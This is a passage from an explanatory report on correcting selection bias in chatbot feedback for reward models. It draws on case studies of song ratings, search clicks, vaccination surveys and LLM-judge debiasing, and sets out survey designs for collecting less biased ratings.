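For Coat, the researchers estimated the weights without random ratings. They used each person's gender, age group, location and interest in fashion, and each coat's type, colour and other features, to predict which coats the person would rate. The gain was modest, even though this was a fairly favourable case for ordinary weighting. People chose which coats to look at, probably in large part by type and colour, but then had to rate them whether they felt strongly or not.

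The lower squared error in the Yahoo result doesn't necessarily mean a better ranking. The weights depended on the star rating but not on the user or song. Suppose a developer weighted feedback on the earlier blunt and warm answers the same way, having learned from a random sample that 75% of all users were satisfied. Each thumbs-up would count as 41.7 users and each thumbs-down as 26.3. The overall estimate would be exactly right, but blunt answers would appear to satisfy 56% of users and warm ones 83%, when the true figures are 80% and 70%. Using one pair of weights for all answers amounts to assuming a constant κ, so it corrects the average without changing the ranking.

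Gupta and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they grouped the Yahoo songs into 25 artificial topics, weighting cut the squared error from 2.56 to 1.08. Ranking matters more for a reward model, and the score for how well the method ranked each user's top three rose only from 0.746 to 0.751, where 1 is perfect.

### Clicks on a search engine

People click on the top search results partly because they are at the top. The standard model of this position bias is

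P(click) = P(user looks at that position) × P(result is relevant)

The formula has the same form as the earlier one for copied answers. But in search engines, the same result sometimes appears in different positions, which helps an analyst separate the two factors.

The Chinese search engine Baidu released 1.2 billion search sessions, along with experts' relevance ratings for about 7,000 queries. The dataset's creators found that four standard corrections did no better overall than using uncorrected clicks. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) suspected that this comparison was flawed, partly because it used a preset estimate of position bias instead of one from Baidu's own data. They cleaned a sample of the data and reran the comparison.

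The table shows their findings for methods that score each result separately. The first two columns of numbers come from small ranking models that used fixed text features from a language model, and the last column comes from language models trained on clicks from scratch. The expert score adds up the experts' ratings of the top ten results, giving less weight to lower positions.

| Correction | Error in predicting clicks (lower is better) | Expert score, small models (higher is better) | Expert score, trained from scratch (higher is better) |
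|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.221 | 7.55 | 7.25 |
| Two-tower | 0.213 | 7.64 | 7.46 |
| RegressionEM | 0.215 | 7.66 | – |
| IPW | 0.214 | 7.44 | 6.30 |

The two-tower method learns one score for position and another for relevance, then ranks by relevance alone. RegressionEM estimates whether an unclicked result was relevant, using the same formula that ImplicitRM applies to uncopied answers.

All three corrections improved click predictions, but none consistently produced much better rankings. IPW made the rankings worse, though anyone judging it by its fit to clicks would have adopted it. The language model trained with IPW scored lower than a random ordering of the results, which would have scored 6.69.

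Other choices mattered more than the corrections. Training a language model to compare the results for a query with one another, instead of scoring each separately, raised its expert score from 7.25 to 8.48 without any correction. Adding either of two corrections to that model lowered the score, to 7.45 with one and 7.80 with the other.

Hager and colleagues don't know why the corrections failed. Position bias was clearly present, since four ways of estimating it gave similar results. But the models trained only on results that Baidu had ranked in its top ten, while the experts also judged results from much further down. Fewer than 13% of the experts' queries appeared in the training data.

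Even a perfect correction for position would also recover only what users would click if they looked at every result, which may not be what experts call relevant. BM25, an old formula that scores a page by the query words it contains, reached 9.54 and beat every model trained on clicks, including those that had the BM25 score as an input. The Baidu study is therefore good evidence that better click prediction doesn't guarantee a better ranking, but weaker evidence that the corrections failed to remove position bias.

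Later papers looked for the cause in Baidu's own ranking. If a search engine already puts the best results at the top, a two-tower model can attribute their clicks to position and learn too little about relevance. *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models* (2024) notes that the evidence for this problem came mainly from simulations, and examines it on Baidu's data. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) finds the explanation unsatisfying, because the model takes both position and relevance into account. It suggests that earlier experiments failed because their simulated search engines never moved a result to a different position, so the effects of position and relevance couldn't be separated. Hager and colleagues had thought this unlikely for Baidu because their estimates of position bias agreed well, but they also noted that Baidu probably moved results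 for reasons the data don't record, not at random.

### A language model's reasoning

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, gave 1,000 arithmetic problems to the model GLM-5.3, then changed one intermediate value in each and checked whether the model reached the new correct answer. Some researchers run this kind of test only on problems the model originally got right, but Pan and Pan scored every problem, so they could measure the effect of that selection directly.

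The model passed 58.1% of the problems it had originally got right and 50.7% of all problems, a gap of 7.4 percentage points. Pan and Pan tried to recover the 50.7% from the selected problems alone. They estimated each problem's chance of selection from the number of operations they could have edited in it, then weighted the problem by the inverse of that chance. Estimating the chance with a smooth curve gave 56.4%, which removed 23% of the gap. Estimating it separately for each number of operations gave 55.5%, which removed 34%.

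The weighting fell short because selection still mattered among problems with the same number of editable operations. For problems with five, the model's pass rate was 49.6% on the selected problems and 42.6% on all of them, and no weight based on the number of operations can remove that difference. Noise from a few huge weights can't explain the shortfall, because the 515 selected problems had an effective sample size of 472. An analyst with only the selected problems would have seen the estimate fall by two or three points and couldn't have known that it should have fallen by seven.

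Selection here depended on a model's correct answers rather than on people's decisions to respond. It was also much milder than in chatbot feedback, since about half of the problems remained.

### Vaccination surveys

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with official records of how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

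| Survey | Typical number of respondents | Error in May 2021 | Main weighting variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points | Age, gender, state |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points | Age, sex, state, education, race |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per survey | 4 points | Age, gender, education, race, region, income and often political party |

The smallest survey's 95% confidence interval contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. By Meng's formula, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses in April were equivalent to a random sample of fewer than ten. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found a similar pattern in India, where the Facebook survey's error averaged 37%, compared with 14% for a survey about a tenth of its size.

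The Facebook survey's weights left out education and race. After weighting, people with at most a high-school education made up 21% of its sample but 39% of adults, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. These omissions can't fully explain the survey's error, because Household Pulse weighted by education and race and was still 14 points off. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one round of the Axios–Ipsos survey using only age and gender, to roughly imitate the Facebook weights. Its error rose by only one point, to two points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey at the time. Axios–Ipsos recruits its panel by post from a random sample of addresses and provides internet access to members who lack it. Bradley and colleagues conclude that careful recruitment matters at least as much as weighting.

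The most likely remaining cause is that vaccination, or an attitude linked to it, affected who responded. Andridge (2023) suggests in *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias* that people opposed to vaccines were less willing to answer a pandemic survey. The effect needn't have been strong. If 60% of adults had received a dose, a 17-point overestimate would mean that vaccinated people were about 2.2 times as likely to respond as unvaccinated people.

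Andridge then tested whether a sensitivity analysis could have caught the error. She predicted vaccination from age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, and measured how far respondents differed from the population on that prediction. Her method allows for a range of possibilities, from response that depends only on those demographics to response that depends on vaccination itself. The resulting intervals contained the official figure in every round of both large surveys, while the surveys' own intervals did so only twice. However, her intervals were less precise. When she applied the method to vaccine hesitancy, which demographics predict less well, they were about 30 to 40 points wide.

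The method assumes that the hidden bias runs in the same direction as the visible one, which was true here. That assumption would be false for the blunt and warm answers. Raters disproportionately saw warm answers, which also got better ratings, so the method would treat raters as happier than everyone else. It would lower the estimate to 60% or less, when 75% of users were satisfied.

The designers of the Facebook survey built it partly to compare places. In *Big data, big problems*, they show that its ranking of states by vaccination rate matched official data poorly in late March, when most states had similar rates, but well by early May (a rank correlation of 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match). Even in March, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as accurately. Bradley and colleagues reply that the survey's error grew over those months, so it exaggerated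 how fast vaccination was rising. Both sides are right. A developer could similarly get a fair ranking of products from ratings that misstate both the level of satisfaction and its trend.

### Which of these conditions hold for chatbot feedback

The large gain in the Yahoo test depended on having ratings of randomly chosen songs, made on the same scale as the voluntary ratings and by some of the same users. Chatbot developers don't get such ratings from ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. No published study appears to have repeated the test on a chatbot by correcting users' voluntary ratings and checking the result against ratings from a random sample of users and answers.

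Without random ratings, a correction's success depends on how well the recorded facts explain who responds. They explained enough to help with the coats, but too little in the arithmetic test and the surveys. Chatbot logs include the full text of every conversation, which is far more detail than a survey's demographic questions provide, but they don't capture how a user's verdict affects whether they click. Chatbot response rates are also close to those of the failed surveys, in which about 7% of people invited to Household Pulse responded, as did roughly 1% of the Facebook users who saw an invitation on a given day.

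The feedback must also measure what the developer wants to know. Yahoo's training and test data both recorded how much people liked songs, but Baidu's clicks and expert labels may have measured different things. A developer who checked corrected thumbs ratings against expert fact-checks would also have trouble telling whether a poor match meant that the correction had failed or that the ratings and fact-checks measured different things.

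The Facebook survey's success in ranking states is the most encouraging result for reward models, which also need accurate rankings more than accurate levels. Ranking the states well required the bias to be similar in each one. Similar bias is more plausible across states than across a model's answers. The state people live in probably does little to change how vaccination affects their willingness to fill in a survey, but a warm or apologetic answer may itself discourage a dissatisfied user from complaining.

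## How can feedback be collected so that it needs less correction?

Weighting nearly halved the error in predicted song ratings because Yahoo had asked people to rate songs picked at random. A chatbot developer can similarly ask users to rate responses picked at random. It then sets some of the probabilities that affect which responses get rated, instead of having to guess them, although no design gets feedback from everyone.

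### Asking users at random

The simplest design is to pick answers at random, ask the users who received them whether they were satisfied, and count how many users decline to answer. The developer then doesn't have to assume that people who volunteer a rating resemble everyone else.

Kapa's *User satisfaction* describes a survey like this in the company's website chatbot. Each question has a 4% chance of triggering a request for a rating from 1 to 5, and a user who gets a request gets no more for 30 days. Because of the waiting period, frequent users are asked to rate a smaller share of their questions. Someone who asks 100 questions a month will get a request about once in 125 questions, and someone who asks one a month about once in 26. Kapa set the rule, so it can calculate these rates and weight the ratings accordingly.

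Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, shows users the survey question "How is Claude doing this session?" According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, users can set the probability that the question appears, and the survey records when they choose "Dismiss". Calculating the reply rate requires this count of refusals.

Suppose 75% of users are satisfied and a developer learns the true verdicts on 1,000 randomly chosen answers. The 95% margin of error is

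1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000) = 2.7 percentage points

Now suppose the developer has to ask those 1,000 users, and 40% reply (32% of the satisfied ones and 64% of the dissatisfied ones). The developer gets 240 positive replies and 160 negative ones, so 60% are positive, with a margin of error of 4.8 points. The true satisfaction rate is about ten points above the top of that interval. If the developer assumes nothing about the 600 people who didn't reply, satisfaction could be anywhere from 24% to 84%.

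This is still far better than thumbs data. If 1% of users had left ratings and 60% of those were positive, the range would run from 0.6% to 99.6%, and the response ratio κ could be as high as 166. A 40% reply rate caps κ at 3.5 in this example, since dissatisfied users can't reply more than 100% of the time. A developer who assumes κ is between 1 and 3 could narrow the range to 60–82%.

Ranking two styles of answer is still hard, because each style has its own 60-point range. Asking people directly for a rating may make κ more similar across styles, since they no longer need to be annoyed before they think of rating. The next design could test this guess.

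### Following up the silent users

In 1946 the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed mailing questionnaires and then interviewing a random subset of the people who didn't reply. Similarly, a chatbot could ask a random subset of the users who gave no feedback a single question at their next visit, perhaps with a small reward. The developer would then have evidence about silent users and wouldn't have to assume that they resemble those who gave feedback.

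Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2009), in *Estimation of Mean in Presence of Non Response Using Exponential Estimator*, give the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator as

(n₁ȳ₁ + n₂ȳ₂) / n

Of the n people in the original sample, n₁ replied, with an average verdict of ȳ₁, and n₂ did not. The silent people whom the researchers followed up gave an average verdict of ȳ₂. Suppose the developer follows up 120 of the 600 silent users, all of them answer, and 102 (85%) are satisfied. The estimate is (400 × 60% + 600 × 85%) / 1,000 = 75%, which matches the true satisfaction rate.

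Each follow-up verdict stands for five people, which makes the estimate noisier. When the population is large, its variance is

[S² + (f − 1) × W × S₂²] / n

where S² is the variance of all users' verdicts, S₂² is the variance among silent users, W is the silent share, and f is the number of silent users that each follow-up represents. Here the margin of error is 4.4 points, compared with 2.7 if all 1,000 had replied at once.

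Following up a sample of the people missing from a dataset can greatly change an estimate. *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment* covers clinics in Zambia that had lost touch with 17% of their patients. Researchers tried to trace about a tenth of the 28,111 missing patients, and found out whether the patient was alive in 75% of those cases. Including these results raised the estimated two-year death rate from 1.9% to 7.0%.

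Following up with nonrespondents can also show that there was little to correct. *Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* (Herbert Smith, 2009) describes a survey of about 165,000 nurses, in which 27% replied in California and 39% in Pennsylvania. The researchers sent a shorter questionnaire with a financial incentive to a random sample of 1,300 nurses who had not replied, and 91% of them responded. In California, 10.6% of these nurses were men, compared with 6.0% of the original respondents, but the two groups gave their hospitals the same average rating. Combining the two groups' ratings produced an estimate with four to five times the total error of the original one, because it relied so heavily on a few hundred people. Smith says the team would have preferred to know beforehand whether there was any bias.

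The main weakness is that people may not reply to the second request either. Tom Smith's *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (2006) cites two American surveys in which about 40% of silent people replied to a second, more intensive attempt. If 48 of the chatbot's 120 users reply and 36 of them are satisfied, overall satisfaction is estimated at 69%, assuming those 48 are typical of silent users. Without any assumption about the other 72, it could be anywhere from 42% to 78%.

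People who reply late can differ greatly from people who never reply. Li, Ying and colleagues (2025) studied a postal survey about the 2020 US election in *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data*. Reported turnout was 87.9% among people who answered the first invitation and 81.9% among those who answered the second. The official figures imply turnout of only 42.4% among those who never answered.

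Li and colleagues therefore assume that voting multiplied a person's odds of replying by the same factor at the first two invitations. Their turnout estimates came very close to the official figures. The same assumption gives a satisfaction rate of 75% when applied to the chatbot's two rounds of replies. The assumption works in this example because dissatisfaction has almost the same effect on the odds of replying in both rounds. A developer couldn't check this from the replies, and it would be false if many users always answered the first request.

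### Randomising reminders and buttons

A developer can also vary how easy the request is to ignore, for example by reminding a random half of users or moving the rating button for them. This random variation provides the variable that Heckman's selection model requires.

Even without that model, a difference in positive share between the two halves is evidence that satisfaction is related to who replies. Equal shares are less informative, because a reminder that multiplies everyone's chance of replying by the same factor leaves κ unchanged.

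Reminders are cheap, and they seem to work better than rewards. In a survey of professors, *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) found that the completion rate was about 1.9% with no incentive or reminder and 4.5% with both, mostly because of the reminders. *Incentives and participation in a medical survey* found that incentives did not affect participation in Norway. At the professors' completion rates, asking 10,000 people in each group would produce 190 and 450 replies, and the difference between the groups' shares of positive replies could have a margin of error of about 8.5 points. A survey on a large chatbot could easily include a million people in each group, which would reduce the margin to less than one point.

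*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) tested this approach on a Norwegian survey about work, which could be checked against official records. People who took part had very different labour market outcomes from people who didn't. The researchers had randomised the incentives, and used them in a model that allows for two kinds of hidden difference between the two groups. The model produced ranges that were narrower and closer to the truth than those from other methods.

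*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) also used random reminders. It relies on the same condition as Heckman's model, that the reminders change who replies but not the outcome being measured. In a chatbot, moving the rating button could break this condition, since a rating button beside the copy button will collect accidental clicks. Most users will also not give feedback even with a reminder.

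### Showing some users a different answer

The designs so far reveal little about answers that the model rarely gives. In the earlier example, a chatbot suggested mediation to only ten of 10,000 tenants. The developer could instead have it suggest mediation to 500 tenants (5%) chosen at random. Voluntary feedback at a rate of 1% would then yield about five ratings of the advice, and a direct request with a 40% reply rate would yield 200. The developer would rely on these ratings rather than on a reward model's prediction for mediation. If the answers otherwise stayed the same, the coverage constant C for a new model that suggests mediation half the time would fall from at least 500 to about 10.

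For Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, the gold standard is to randomly assign both prompts and answers across a representative population. Randomising only the answers is more practical because people still ask their own questions, but the results may not hold for people who ask different ones.

Experimenting this way gives some users a worse answer. If mediation satisfies ten percentage points fewer tenants than a letter, about 50 more people will be dissatisfied. That may be acceptable when both suggestions are reasonable, but it would be indefensible to give a random 5% of parents a different dose of paracetamol to see how they rate it. By a similar principle, doctors in clinical trials randomise treatments only when they are unsure which is better. A developer could limit experiments to alternatives that experts have approved, and exclude subjects such as medication, suicide and legal deadlines.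 Positivity would then fail for the excluded answers, so experts would need to assess them without users seeing them.

Side-by-side choices in ChatGPT and A/B tests of new models are already experiments of this kind, although an A/B test usually varies the whole model at once. In both, users still choose whether to give feedback.

### Labelling a random sample of the log

People can also label logged answers that users never rated. If the developer picks 1,000 of these at random, all of them can be labeled, which avoids the problem of users not replying. An expert may need several minutes per answer, so these labels are expensive. Developers can combine them with cheaper labels that cover the whole log, such as a language model's estimates of whether each user was satisfied.

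Prediction-powered inference does this by using the labels to measure the judge's average error. Let f(x) be the judge's prediction for an answer. With N unlabelled answers x̃ⱼ and n labelled answers xᵢ, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ f(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ − f(xᵢ)]

This is the doubly robust formula again, but the developer chose which answers to label and so knows the propensities.

Suppose the judge marks 68% of a million answers as satisfying. In the labelled sample of 1,000, it marks 680 as satisfying, but 750 are labelled satisfying. It missed 90 satisfied users and wrongly counted 20 dissatisfied ones. The correction is therefore +7 points, and the estimate is 75%. The margin of error is 2.0 points, compared with 2.7 for the labels alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 1,800 labels.

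*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows that these intervals are valid without any assumptions about the predicting model. However, the labelled and unlabelled cases must come from the same distribution, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) states. Voluntary thumbs ratings don't meet this condition, so using them as the labels would correct the judge towards the opinions of people who rate answers.

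A bad judge can also make the estimate less precise. If it disagreed with 300 of the 1,000 labels, missing 180 satisfied users and counting 120 dissatisfied ones as satisfied, the margin would be 3.4 points, which is wider than the margin from the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying every prediction by a number λ chosen from the data. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the labels, and at λ = 1 it is the formula above. For the bad judge, the best λ is about 0.25 and the margin is 2.6 points.

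### Whose verdict does an outside rater give?

The main objection to outside raters is that they substitute their judgment for the user's. A rater who reads the tenant's conversation can't ask what she wanted, and may approve of an accurate answer that was no use to her. If raters approve of 68% of answers when 75% satisfied the user, 1,000 labels will give a precise estimate of rater approval rather than user satisfaction. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users to explain their choices, which would reveal some of their aims, but the results would again depend on which users agree to explain.

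How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to measure. For factual accuracy, an expert's label is better than the user's verdict, since users can't mark down mistakes they don't notice. For tone or usefulness, the user is usually the better judge. A developer who wants users' verdicts could treat the outside labels as another cheap source and correct them with a random survey of users. The survey would need thorough follow-up with users who don't respond, because their absence would otherwise bias the correction.

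### Correcting an AI judge during training

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to training on choices between two answers. Their main method, Debiased DPO (DDPO), uses many pairs with a language model's labels and a smaller set that also has human labels. Let ℓ be the ordinary DPO loss on a pair. The corrected loss is

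average of ℓ(AI label) over the large set − average of w × [ℓ(AI label) − ℓ(human label)] over the human-labelled set

The second average estimates how far the AI labels distort the loss. The weight w compares how likely each set's source was to write the pair of answers. These weights become very uneven for long answers, but a developer who labels a random sample of the same log can set them all to 1. The weights don't correct for unusual human raters.

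The theory assumes that the human labels reflect the preferences the developer cares about, that the weights stay within limits, that the Bradley–Terry model holds, and that the language model can represent the best policy. A better judge tightens the error bound, because the part that comes from limited human data is proportional to √(ν/n), where ν is how often the judge and people disagree and n is the number of human labels. A disagreement rate of 10% shrinks this part as much as ten times as many human labels would.

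In most of the tests, Xia and colleagues randomly flipped 40% of the labels in a dataset to imitate a poor AI judge, then restored the true labels for 20% of the pairs. They compared DDPO with ordinary DPO trained on the mixture and with DPO trained on all the true labels. The table gives win rates in per cent, which are comparable only within a row because the opponents differ between tests.

| Test | DPO, mixed labels | DDPO | DPO, all true labels |
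|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| Summaries | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Dialogue | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue, weak AI judge corrected by a stronger one | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |

DDPO recovered most of the lost performance, but random flips are easy to correct. If 80% of people prefer one answer, flipping 40% of the labels lowers its share to 56%, so it still wins. But a judge that consistently prefers long answers can reverse the ranking. The last row is more realistic because the weak judge made its own mistakes, agreeing with the stronger one on 62% of pairs. A language model supplied the "human" labels in that test and in the film-review test. The comparison also omits training only on the 20% of pairs with true labels, so it doesn't show how much the AI labels added.

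Their second method, DIPO, avoids the Bradley–Terry assumption by directly estimating how often people would prefer the new model's answers. It beat its uncorrected counterpart in every test, but an older variant that trains on fixed data did slightly better than DIPO on summaries with flipped labels.

### Privacy and survey fatigue

Training a reward model requires the text of the conversation as well as the rating, but users may be willing to share only the rating. Claude Code's survey collects ratings without transcripts, and Anthropic may ask separately to look at the session. Anthropic doesn't train models on the ratings or transcripts from this survey. In December 2025, it interviewed Claude users with a different tool, under terms that allowed it to use their responses to improve its models.

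Asking users for separate consent to share their transcripts protects them but adds another stage of selection. If 40% of users give a rating and a tenth of those share the transcript, the developer can study 4% of the sessions in which it asked for a rating. Labelling logged conversations avoids the request, but it means strangers read about users' evictions and illnesses, and the sample still excludes people who haven't allowed this use of their data.

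Frequent requests also drive people to opt out. One user's guide, *Disable "How is Claude doing this session" feedback prompts in Claude Code*, explains how to turn the survey off. People who turn it off can't be sampled. If they account for 10% of sessions, their missing ratings alone widen the range of possible satisfaction rates by ten percentage points.

A random survey can measure average satisfaction without bothering many users. At a 40% reply rate, collecting 1,000 ratings takes 2,500 requests, so a product with a million monthly users could survey a new sample every month and ask each person only about once every 33 years. Collecting 100,000 ratings a month to train a reward model would require asking a quarter of all users every month. Random surveys are therefore better suited to checking and correcting a larger source of feedback than to replacing it.
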